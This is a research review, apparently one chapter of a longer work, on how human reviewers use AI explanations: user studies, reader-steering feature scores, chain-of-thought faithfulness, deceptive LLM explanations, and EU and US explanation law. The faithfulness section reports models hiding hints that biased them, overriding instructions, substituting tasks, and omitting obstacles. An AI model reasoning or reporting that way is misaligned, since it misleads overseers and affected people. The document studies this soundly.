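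Disclosing a proxy is harder outside the laboratory. Someone has to measure how closely each feature tracks gender, which requires a record of people's gender, and the Prosper data had none. A real model may also use many weak proxies, too many to explain in one chart. Anyone who knows enough to write the disclosure could also ask why the lender is still using the model. Goyal and colleagues answer that reviewers sometimes cannot change a model, for instance when they can only send it cases and read its output. But these reviewers may depend on the vendor for the disclosure, and a vendor seeking approval has little reason to provide it.

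Repeating the disclosure at every decision would at least mean that people didn't have to remember it. In their parole experiment, Daish and colleagues showed a chart of the AI's bias beside each recommendation, after a short video on how to read it. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and the group it harmed 60% of the time. They agreed with 56.6% of the recommendations, compared with 58.9% without the charts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The charts also made the software harder to use, lowering its score on a standard 100-point usability scale from 72.8 to 65.2. Agreement might change more with a real AI that gave useful advice.

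### Overriding the model without correcting it

In the loan study, people accepted fewer women when they could see that the model used gender. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that visible use of gender can also have the opposite effect. Their 600 participants read 14 short biographies, each with an AI recommendation, and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. They earned a small bonus for every correct answer.

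A third of the participants saw only the recommendations. The others also saw words highlighted by LIME, from one of two models. One model used words about the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other used words that predict gender, such as pronouns, "husband" and "wife". Both models were simple enough for the highlights to be faithful. The researchers chose biographies on which the two models agreed, so everyone got the same recommendations, right in eight cases and wrong in six. The errors followed stereotypes, with three female professors labelled as teachers and three male teachers labelled as professors.

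| | Recommendations only | Job words highlighted | Gendered words highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Fairness rating (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gender gap in professors taken for teachers | 19.3 points | Larger | 9.7 points |

The last row compares how often participants mistook female and male professors for teachers. Without explanations, they did so for 41.3% of the women and 21.9% of the men. This gap of 19.4 points is far smaller than the AI's gap of 75 points, since the AI mislabelled three of the four women and none of the three men.

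Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary for the University of Texas, reports that people who saw gendered words highlighted were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation than people who saw job-related words highlighted. But they were no better at identifying wrong recommendations. They became more likely to call a woman a professor whether or not she was one. The gender gap in these errors halved because female professors were mistaken for teachers less often and male professors more often, while overall accuracy stayed about the same.

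Whether this is an improvement depends on the purpose of the review. A recruiter who uses such labels to advertise academic jobs would now exclude men and women professors at more similar rates, so fewer women would miss the advertisement. A court or hospital that relies on a person to catch the model's mistakes would gain nothing. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the two changes that produced it, more correct overrides for women (p = 0.083) and more mistaken overrides for men (p = 0.078), were only marginally significant.

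Job-word highlights had the opposite effect. People became less likely to correct the AI when it called a male teacher a professor (p = 0.011), and the gender gaps grew. Their fairness ratings of the AI were also about a point higher than the other group's, although the recommendations were the same. The highlights were truthful, since this model ignored pronouns, but its errors were just as stereotyped. The law students had made a similar inference about the bail model from a false premise, whereas here the premise was true but did not ensure that women and men would be treated equally.

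The researchers picked the biographies to include these stereotyped errors, so the experiment does not show how common they are in models that use only job words. The concern is still realistic. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier research on the same collection of biographies in which gender disparities persisted after explicit signs of gender, such as pronouns, were removed.

People who thought the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who thought it most fair. Participants rated its fairness after finishing the task, so some may have called the AI unfair to justify overruling it. But the balance of good and bad overrides was much the same at every level of perceived fairness, so a reviewer's low opinion of a model is not a sign that the reviewer can find its mistakes.

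The loan study measured acceptance rates and this one measured errors, so they are hard to compare. Their explanations also differed, which could account for the opposite reactions. The loan chart showed gender next to five ordinary features, any of which could give people a reason to agree with the prediction, while the gendered highlights gave them no such reason. Most real explanations probably look more like the loan chart.

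### Feature scores chosen to steer readers

The explanations in the loan, rental and biography studies came from the models people were using. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Li and Yin instead tested feature scores they had chosen for their effect on the reader. They used four tasks: predicting who earned more than $50,000, predicting who would reoffend within two years, spotting biased text and spotting toxic text. The AI models were right 62% to 86% of the time.

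Li and Yin recorded how 272 people responded to AI predictions and feature scores. They used these records to build a statistical model of readers' behaviour, then selected scores that, according to the model, would move readers towards a chosen answer. They did not need access to the AI, and its predictions stayed the same. In the harmful version, they wanted readers to favour some groups over others, such as men over women when predicting income and white defendants over Black ones when predicting reoffending.

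They tested the altered scores on new participants and compared the results with those from standard SHAP and LIME scores. The last row of the table shows where the harmful scores made decisions less equal than the standard ones did.

| | Income | Reoffending | Biased text | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with SHAP scores | 86 | 89 | 60 | 88 |
| Participants with LIME scores | 65 | 71 | 59 | 85 |
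| Participants with harmful scores | 82 | 92 | 71 | 65 |
| Participants with helpful scores | 77 | 84 | 69 | 46 |
| Gap that harmful scores widened | False positives (p < 0.05) | False positives (p < 0.05) | False negatives (p < 0.01) | False positives, marginal (p < 0.1) |

A false positive is a mistaken "yes", such as predicting that someone will reoffend when they do not. The harmful scores shifted this mistake towards Black defendants. In the income task, they shifted it towards men, whom readers more often wrongly judged to be high earners. A false negative is a mistaken "no", such as overlooking bias in a text. In the biased-text task, readers became more likely to make this mistake with Republican-leaning text than with Democratic-leaning text.

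Li and Yin examined eight gaps, two for each task, and found significant changes in three. At the usual threshold, chance alone would produce fewer than one on average, so this is good evidence that altered scores can make decisions less equal. But four of the gaps showed no significant or even marginal change.

An audit of the model's outputs alone would miss the extra inequality in these results. Every group received the same predictions for the same cases, so comparing the AI's error rates for Black and white defendants would give the same result whichever scores people saw. The extra inequality arose only when people read the scores and made their decisions. To detect it, an auditor would have to compare the final decisions of people who had seen different explanations.

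Participants did not seem to notice anything odd. They rated how transparent, useful, understandable and satisfying the explanations were, how well the scores fitted their own understanding of the problem, and whether they would trust the AI. In three of the tasks, none of these ratings differed significantly between altered and standard scores. This does not prove that participants could not tell the difference, because each saw only one kind of explanation and they were never asked whether anything looked wrong.

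The standard scores were also an undemanding comparison. If scores describe a prediction well, their total should rise and fall with it. For SHAP, the correlation between the two was 0.88 or higher in every task. It ranged from 0.40 to 0.78 for LIME and from 0.38 to 0.73 for the harmful altered scores, so a reader used to LIME would have had little reason to suspect them.

The toxic-text task was the exception. People trusted the AI significantly more with LIME's scores than with the harmful ones (p < 0.01), and felt that LIME's scores fitted their own reasoning slightly better. People also did well on this task, with over 80% of their decisions correct. Someone who can see that a sentence is abusive can also see that the wrong words are highlighted, whereas most people can't similarly check which facts about a stranger predict another arrest.

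### Feature scores chosen to help

Li and Yin also altered scores to improve people's decisions, this time to steer them toward an answer that combined human judgement with the AI's recommendation. The combined answer was generally more accurate than either alone. Compared with SHAP and LIME, the altered scores made people significantly more accurate on income, reoffending and biased text. They made no significant difference on toxic text, where there was less room for improvement. Readers again rated the altered and standard scores about the same.

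Altered explanations do not always lead to worse decisions. People who read the helpful scores made fewer mistakes, even though those scores described the AI no more faithfully than a vendor's cherry-picked ones would. Whether such scores do harm depends on what the reader wants to know. They might help a judge make a better decision about one defendant, but they could mislead a court administrator checking whether the model relied on race, because Li and Yin chose the scores for their effect on readers, regardless of what the model relied on.

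Even the judge would be taking a risk, because the same method produced both the helpful and the harmful scores, and the ratings give little evidence that readers could tell which kind they had. Readers would have to trust whoever chose the target, and could not object to a target they did not know about. A more open approach would display the combined answer as a second recommendation and say where it came from. Li and Yin did not test this, so it is unclear whether people needed altered scores to do better or only better advice.

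## Explanations written by language models (2023 to 2026)

Li and Yin's participants saw scores for individual features. Since 2023, people have increasingly read explanations in prose written by large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT. These models can explain another system's output, but they most often explain their own. Someone who asks a chatbot why a loan application looks weak will get a fluent paragraph within seconds.

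An explanation written as a paragraph is harder to test than a rule list. It covers one applicant and seldom predicts what the model would decide about the next, so its fidelity can't be measured by counting how often its predictions match the model's decisions. Readers can judge whether the reasons make sense, but sensible reasons are not always the ones that produced the answer.

### Reasons that go unmentioned

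*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model's explanation can omit what biased its answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 reasoned step by step through multiple-choice questions. Some prompts began with worked examples in which the right answer was always (A), and others suggested a wrong answer. These changes lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' explanations supported the wrong answers with reasons drawn from the questions themselves and systematically omitted the pattern or the suggestion. On questions about people, the models gave answers that followed social stereotypes and justified them on other grounds.

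Later studies turned this into a standard test. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the explanation mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, applied the test to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its chain of thought mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. The figure for DeepSeek's R1 was 39%.

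*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model might use the hint and also work through real steps towards the answer, and the text might describe those steps accurately but omit the hint. If an applicant's race influenced the model in the same way, the explanation would leave out what a reviewer needed to know.

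The omission need not be deliberate. A language model learns to write text that is probable given its training data, and a probable reason may not be the true one. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares such explanations to confabulation, in which patients with certain brain injuries give plausible but false reasons for their behaviour. The paper suggests only that the two cases may be alike in structure, since the patients sincerely believe their explanations and a model may not. Nisbett and Wilson found in 1977 that healthy people's explanations of their choices also often do not match the processes behind those choices.

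The missing information may still be present inside the model. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes did as well at predicting whether it would use a hint as a second language model that had read the entire chain of thought. Probes applied after the reasoning did better. People who read only the text therefore lack some of the information the model contains.

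*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that how much a chain of thought reveals also depends on where and how a cue reaches the model. A single faithfulness percentage for a model can therefore be a poor guide to its behavior in a different product.

Models can also drop part of their task without mentioning it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) categorised chains of thought from models that had not stayed faithful to the documents they were given. In these, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, mostly discussed how the documents were organised and never mentioned that it had overridden its instructions. Claude carried out a safety evaluation instead of the task. Its reasoning looked responsible, and a reader who had not seen the original instruction could not have noticed the substitution. However, the paper also found that when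 a model reasoned explicitly towards being faithful to the documents, it almost always followed through.

The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI reported in "Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol" (November 2026) that in two of its alignment tests, these models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

### False reasons for believing a headline

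These tests measured what the text left out, but not its effect on readers. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest experiments on readers, in which 1,192 participants made 23,840 judgements about news headlines and trivia statements. Each person rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI's verdict on each and could then revise the rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason for it.

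The researchers set the verdicts themselves and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write a justification for each. The explanations were arguments about the headline, not descriptions of how a model had reached its verdict. The experiment therefore tests whether a written argument can make people believe a falsehood, which is a different danger from hiding a model's use of race.

The table gives the reported effects of a wrong verdict on belief, in points on the five-point scale. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

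| | False headlines | True headlines | False trivia | True trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71* | −1.72* | +1.19* | −2.57* |
| Further effect of an explanation | +0.32* | −0.72* | +0.01 | −0.28 |

Explanations made wrong verdicts on headlines more convincing, although the verdict alone had more than twice the effect of the added explanation. Explanations made no significant difference for trivia. The researchers suggest that people have less at stake in trivia and will accept a verdict without a reason.

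*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the preprint, leaves out the trivia results. It reports 11,780 judgements by the 589 people who rated headlines, and the effects are the same as in the preprint. Without the trivia results, someone who read only this version would probably think the effects are more general than they are.

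Both titles state that deceptive explanations were more convincing than honest ones. The evidence is that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 points for false ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the result may have a simpler explanation. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one. If people's first ratings leaned towards the truth, deceptive explanations had more room to change them, even if they were no better as arguments.

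Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the AI's deceptive explanation was logically invalid than when it was valid (p = 0.02). The researchers called an explanation valid if its truth would guarantee the truth of the verdict. For a false headline about Planned Parenthood announcing an event called "Abort-a-Palooza", the deceptive explanation described a bus tour with a different name. This explanation was invalid because the tour could be real and the headline still false. For true headlines that the AI called false, validity made no significant difference to belief (−0.31, p = 0.13).

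The two estimates are nearly the same size, so the data do not show that logic matters for one kind of headline and not the other. The comparison also covers only 28 headlines. Valid and invalid explanations mostly accompanied different headlines, and some headlines may have been easier to believe. Still, the result is evidence against the popular reading of the copying-machine study, that people will accept any reason.

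Checking an explanation's logic can expose an invalid argument, but not a valid argument from a false premise. To reject the latter, a reader has to know or look up the facts. People who scored well on a short test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation (0.18 points, p = 0.02). The researchers suspect overconfidence, but they did not test what participants actually knew.

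### Nearly equal trust in right and wrong answers

*When AI Persuades* measured how much 205 participants trusted an AI's answers. Each participant saw answers to 40 questions on subjects from medicine to law, and 30 of the answers were wrong. Every answer came with an explanation written by a language model. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what it was based on, such as the explanation or their own knowledge. They named the explanation in about 65% of cases, whether the answer was right or wrong.

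| Average trust (1 to 7) | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Credited the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Relied on own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |

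The researchers emphasise the first row. When people credited the explanation, they trusted wrong answers about as much as right ones, and the difference of 0.06 points was not significant (p = 0.253). If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about a quarter of such experiments. But a small real difference could easily produce the same result, so this does not prove that trust was equal.

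The published figures imply a confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.16 points for the difference in ratings between right and wrong answers. This is consistent with no difference or a slight preference for right answers, but not a large one. To claim equality, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand which differences were too small to matter, then show that the whole interval fell within that limit. The true interval is probably wider, because this calculation treats every rating as independent even though each person gave 40.

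A more serious problem is that the first row leaves out many of the readers who noticed something wrong. It includes only people who credited the explanation, and those who spotted an error had good reason to say that they had relied on their own knowledge. Over all ratings, right answers scored 0.37 points higher than wrong ones (p < 0.001), so readers could tell them apart to some extent, though not very well.

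In the second row, people who relied on their own knowledge rated wrong answers 4.47 on average, almost the same as people who credited the explanation. The two groups differed mainly on right answers, which those relying on their own knowledge trusted much more. Knowledge seems to have helped people confirm right answers more than reject wrong ones. It is unclear from the ratings whether these people knew less than they thought or whether a persuasive explanation weakened their objections.

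Question difficulty had a clearer effect. People trusted wrong answers over a point less than right ones on easy questions, but 0.20 points more on hard ones (p = 0.009). They also trusted wrong answers more in medicine and business, perhaps because the explanations there consisted of facts and figures that participants could not check. In mathematics, history and law, people were much more suspicious of wrong answers.

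All these numbers are ratings, and nobody had to accept or reject an answer. Someone who gives a 4.5, half a point above the middle of the scale, might accept the AI's answer, ignore it, or look the answer up before deciding.

### Accepting answers that are too hard to check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge whether DeepSeek R1's answers to exam problems were right or wrong. The problems came from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges and were meant to be too hard for the participants to solve. Each participant saw eight problems, four of them with wrong answers, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people.

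| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | |
| R1's full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of it | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

The paper concludes that one-sided arguments and chains of thought are persuasive without being informative, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The evidence in the table is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so a difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points and two-sided ones lowered it by 7.3, and either change could be due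 to chance. The main text reports no significance tests.

The chain of thought helped people more than Palod and colleagues acknowledge. People who read it accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. Palod and colleagues also calculate "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 41% to 44% in the other groups. That result is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that explanations increased false trust.

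The most troubling results are in the table's last column, which shows how often people found an explanation helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer. They found the one-sided argument helpful most often, although a different model wrote it after R1 had answered. They found R1's own chain of thought helpful least often. When they did find it helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers but judged only 55.8% correctly, compared with 66.7% when they found it unhelpful. People's sense of having understood the model was a poor guide to how it reached its answer and whether that answer was right.

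Palod and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar results. In a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, participants who each saw only one kind of explanation rated answers as equally trustworthy whether the explanations were unfaithful or genuine. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations of answers to general-knowledge questions increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on the wrong answers when they saw sources or inconsistencies in the explanation.

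*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions when making decisions, with at least as large an increase for wrong predictions as for right ones. Participants who saw only the predictions relied more on the right ones than on the wrong ones. Those who also saw explanations lost some of this discernment, and their average accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Unlike the practitioners in Kaur's 2024 experiment, who rushed, these participants took longer to decide when the explanations were persuasive, so haste does not seem to be the reason.

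### Puzzles, logic questions and a revised p-value

Explanations have also helped people catch errors. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared a visual task and a verbal one. In both, university students answered ten difficult questions with the help of an AI that was right on six and wrong on four. The students earned money for each correct answer, and the researchers recorded error recovery, the share of the AI's mistakes that the students corrected.

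In the visual task, people solved puzzles by working out the rule behind a grid of shapes and completing it. Explanations did not raise accuracy beyond what the AI's answer alone achieved. People who read explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, while those shown the AI's probability for each option instead corrected 37.5%. These percentages fit 13 and 30 corrections out of 80, from 20 people in each group.

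This evidence against explanations is statistically weaker than it looks. The paper first appeared in April 2026, and its August revision reports p = 0.055 for the comparison, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The revision therefore describes probabilities as having the highest recovery in this sample and does not claim a significant advantage. The result also does not show that the two are equally good, because with 20 people per group, a large real difference could easily miss the threshold.

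A smaller experiment on the same kind of puzzle showed 27 students the AI's answer first and then an explanation. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, which could be chance. Students' confidence before seeing the AI's answer mattered more. The least confident switched to a conflicting AI answer in 81.8% of cases, compared with 35.9% for the most confident.

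The verbal task used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and had 80 participants. Those who read explanations by a language model did best. They corrected 47.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only its answer, and also did better than those who read explanations by experts or saw the AI's probabilities. The probabilities helped little because they were often very high for wrong answers.

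The percentages are again consistent with 20 people per group, which would mean 38 and 22 corrections out of 80. The paper reports the same test result for error recovery as for overall accuracy, which may be a copying mistake, so the strength of the evidence is uncertain. The direction of the difference is still plausible, because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, and both the question and the explanation are in words. A reader can compare each step of the explanation with the question and may find the one that fails. Someone checking an explanation of a visual puzzle first has to work out which shapes the sentences describe.

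Cohen and colleagues point out that the two tasks also differed in the model, the quality of the explanations and how the probabilities were spread. The experiments therefore can't show that the shared language made the difference.

### Errors on the page

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether the format of a model's reasoning affects how well people find errors in it. They recruited 50 people in university classes. They had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, factual research and logic, and presented its reasoning in six formats. They kept only problems that it solved correctly in every format, then planted a single error in some of the texts, such as a wrong sum or an assumption that contradicted the question. Participants had to find the faulty step, if there was one.

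| Format | Found the planted error | Saw an error in a correct text | Chose it as their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Problem split into smaller questions | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Most common of several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer with little reasoning | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan followed by its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
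| General template applied to the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Plain steps worked best. More people preferred a plan than any other format, but they missed over two fifths of the errors with it. People also thought errors were easiest to locate when the problem was split into smaller questions. They did find most of the errors in that format, but they also raised the most false alarms.

The false-alarm rates are less reliable than they look, since they fit two people out of 26 for plain steps and five out of 26 for plans. The preference for plans over plain steps is also narrow, at 13 votes to 11. The gap in errors found, 95.5% against 57.1%, is much harder to explain by chance, but the formats also differed in length and wording, so structure may not be the only cause.

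The experiment shows that readers can be very good at checking a text when the error is in it, but this ability does not help in every case. Palod's participants had the full reasoning in front of them and still accepted about half the wrong answers, because they lacked the physics and mathematics to judge the steps. Checking a headline requires facts from outside the text, so the reader has to consult another source. Citations can make that easier if the reader opens them, but unopened citations only make the explanation look better supported.

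Checking an explanation's steps for errors does not show whether it matches how the model reached its answer. Lim and colleagues did not tell readers how GPT-5 had arrived at its answers, and their method did not assume that the text was a faithful record. If a hint or an applicant's race decided the answer but every stated step is correct, readers will find no faulty step, and outside sources contain no information about what happened inside the model.

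Someone with access to the model can look for such omissions by experiment. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) does this for language models that decide whom to interview, whose loan to approve and which students to admit. The method tests whether a characteristic changes the model's yes-or-no decisions, and excludes it if the model's chain of thought mentions it. In the hiring task, the method found biases that a reader of the explanations would not have learned about.

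The method needs a large number of decisions because it tests many characteristics at once. Its loan data set contained 2,500 synthetic applications, whereas a rejected applicant has only one application.

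## Human review of explanations as a legal and practical safeguard (to December 2026)

A rejected applicant can't run thousands of test applications, but may have a legal right to an explanation. European and American laws rely on people reading explanations when an organisation starts using a system, when an employee supervises it, and when someone contests a decision. In each case, the explanation usually comes from the party whose system or decision is in question.

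### Oversight and explanation under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems, from deployers, which use them in their work. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include those for hiring staff and scoring borrowers.

Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. Providers must also supply "concise, complete, correct and clear" instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups of people. A bank that buys a credit model would learn about it mainly from these instructions, which the seller writes.

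Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a system's provider to enable the people who supervise it to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether awareness is enough, since a system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause over-reliance.

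Article 14 requires a second person's check only for remote biometric identification, such as a face match. At least two competent people must separately verify the identification before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. They can check a face match by looking at the faces, but a supervisor who wants to verify the reasons for a credit score has nothing comparable to look at.

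The European Commission's *Article 86* lets people demand an explanation from the deployer of a high-risk system if a decision relies on that system and, in their view, significantly harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must describe the system's role in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken". The article does not mention how the model works, and it applies only where no other EU law grants the same right.

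All three articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 13 and 14 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These two articles will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products such as medical devices.

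Article 86 was not postponed. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives the starting date as 2 August 2026, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman, confirms that provisions outside the postponement apply from that day. The article's practical force is less certain, because the right depends on a system being high-risk and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed.

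Another gap is that the Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Read literally, this would let a private lender keep using an unchanged model from 2026 without ever owing its customers an explanation under Article 86. Those customers would have to rely on older law.

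### An explanation that contradicted the decision

That older law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. When a computer makes a significant decision without human involvement, the person affected can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the organisation that processed their data. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A judge who weighs a risk score against other evidence might still fall outside the rule.

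The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled much of what this information must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

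An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this information was insufficient. The company disclosed nothing more, but the Vienna authorities refused to enforce the ruling because they thought the company had done enough. CK appealed, and the court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data counted as equal. The company would also have to supply scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

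The Court of Justice confirmed that people have "a genuine right to an explanation". A company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that a person can understand which of their data it used. A bare formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because people could not easily understand either. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand how the company used the data, which the judgment implies but does not say in those words.

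The Court's test requires an explanation to be faithful, and high fidelity alone would not satisfy it. E3, the high-fidelity rule list from the bail study, would fail because a defendant who read it could not have understood that the model used race.

The Court also suggested that a company could tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Alice, the fictional loan applicant, received this kind of explanation when her lender said that more income and experience would have got her the loan. The judgment does not settle whether companies must report the effect of every piece of data they took into account or can choose which changes to mention. Alice would learn that being a man would also have been enough if they must report everything, but she might not if they can choose.

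The Vienna court had asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation, because otherwise a company could give a false one. The Court of Justice held that people can check whether their own data are correct, but it did not adopt the expert's list or set a general test. If a company objects that a fuller answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must hand the material to a supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Officials can therefore obtain evidence that the person receiving the explanation cannot.

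CK could tell something was wrong because a very good score did not fit a refusal. The Court ruled that the company would have to explain the mismatch, but did not treat it as proof of deceit. If the company had reported a poor score with plausible reasons, CK would have had no contradiction to bring to court, even if those reasons were false.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

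In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1970s law, also requires a lender that turns down an applicant to state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered. Its official commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and a lender can name a factor without saying how it counted against the applicant.

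A lender using the college model from the loan study could truthfully tell a woman that her college was a main reason for the refusal. She would not learn that college served as a proxy for sex, because the model marked down colleges that admitted mainly women. She could get a copy of her credit report and correct any errors, but it would not show how the lender had weighed her college.

| Rule | Who writes the explanation | Who reads it | What the reader can check it against |
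|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Provider | Deployer and its staff | The system's output once it is in use |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Person affected | Little except the decision itself |
| GDPR | Organisation that made the decision or score | Person affected | Their own data; an authority or court may see more |
| US credit law | Lender | Applicant | Their credit report |

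### Explainers with something to hide

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue that laws like these rely too heavily on explanations. They call a setting cooperative when the explainer and the reader want the same thing, as when engineers debug their own model or a company develops a diagnostic tool with the doctors who will use it. A setting is adversarial when their interests conflict. For example, a bank that refuses someone a loan has a reason to give an explanation that is hard to dispute, because it knows the customer may use the explanation to challenge the decision.

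A complicated model has no single correct post-hoc explanation. Different methods, or different settings of one method, can give different reasons for the same refusal, so the bank can pick the reasons that suit it. An outsider would struggle to show that it had picked unfairly.

Bordt and colleagues argued that testing the explanation does not solve the problem. An examiner who has only one decision can at best check that the explanation is consistent with it. A stronger test requires the model's decisions about many other people, but an examiner who has those can look for discrimination in them directly, which makes the explanation redundant. They concluded that a society unwilling to leave the owners of black boxes any discretion would have to forbid black boxes and require readable models, as Rudin had recommended.

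The argument is persuasive for discrimination, which shows up across many decisions. It is less persuasive for a customer who wants to know whether the bank has the wrong income on file, because a table of other people's outcomes would not show that. Review can also fail for reasons other than conflicting interests. In the trial of clinicians with a biased model, the heat maps showed that the model was relying on areas outside the lungs, but the clinicians' accuracy recovered little.

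In *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) made a related argument about services that people can reach only over a network. A nightclub bouncer who turns a man away because of his race can blame his shoes, and the man cannot inspect the real rule. A remote service can likewise justify a refusal with an invented rule that uses only permitted features and gives the same answer in that case. They showed that nobody can detect the lie from a single explanation.

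Comparing cases can expose a misleading explanation. If two people are identical in every permitted feature but get different answers, no rule based only on those features can account for both. Le Merrer and Trédan found that an observer is unlikely to come across such a contradiction in practice. This may be because exact matches are rare. The bail records, for example, have 35 features besides race and gender. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be 2³⁵, or about 34 billion, possible records, and the data cover only about 32,000 defendants. Real features are correlated, so matches are more common than this suggests, but most defendants would still have no exact match.

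An explanation that states a general rule is easier to contradict. The bail model labels an African American man risky if he does not pay rent. If the court left out race and told him that men who do not pay rent are risky, one white man who paid no rent and whom the model labeled "not risky" would disprove the rule. The defendant is unlikely to know of such a man, but the court could find one in its files.

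### What a false explanation can cost

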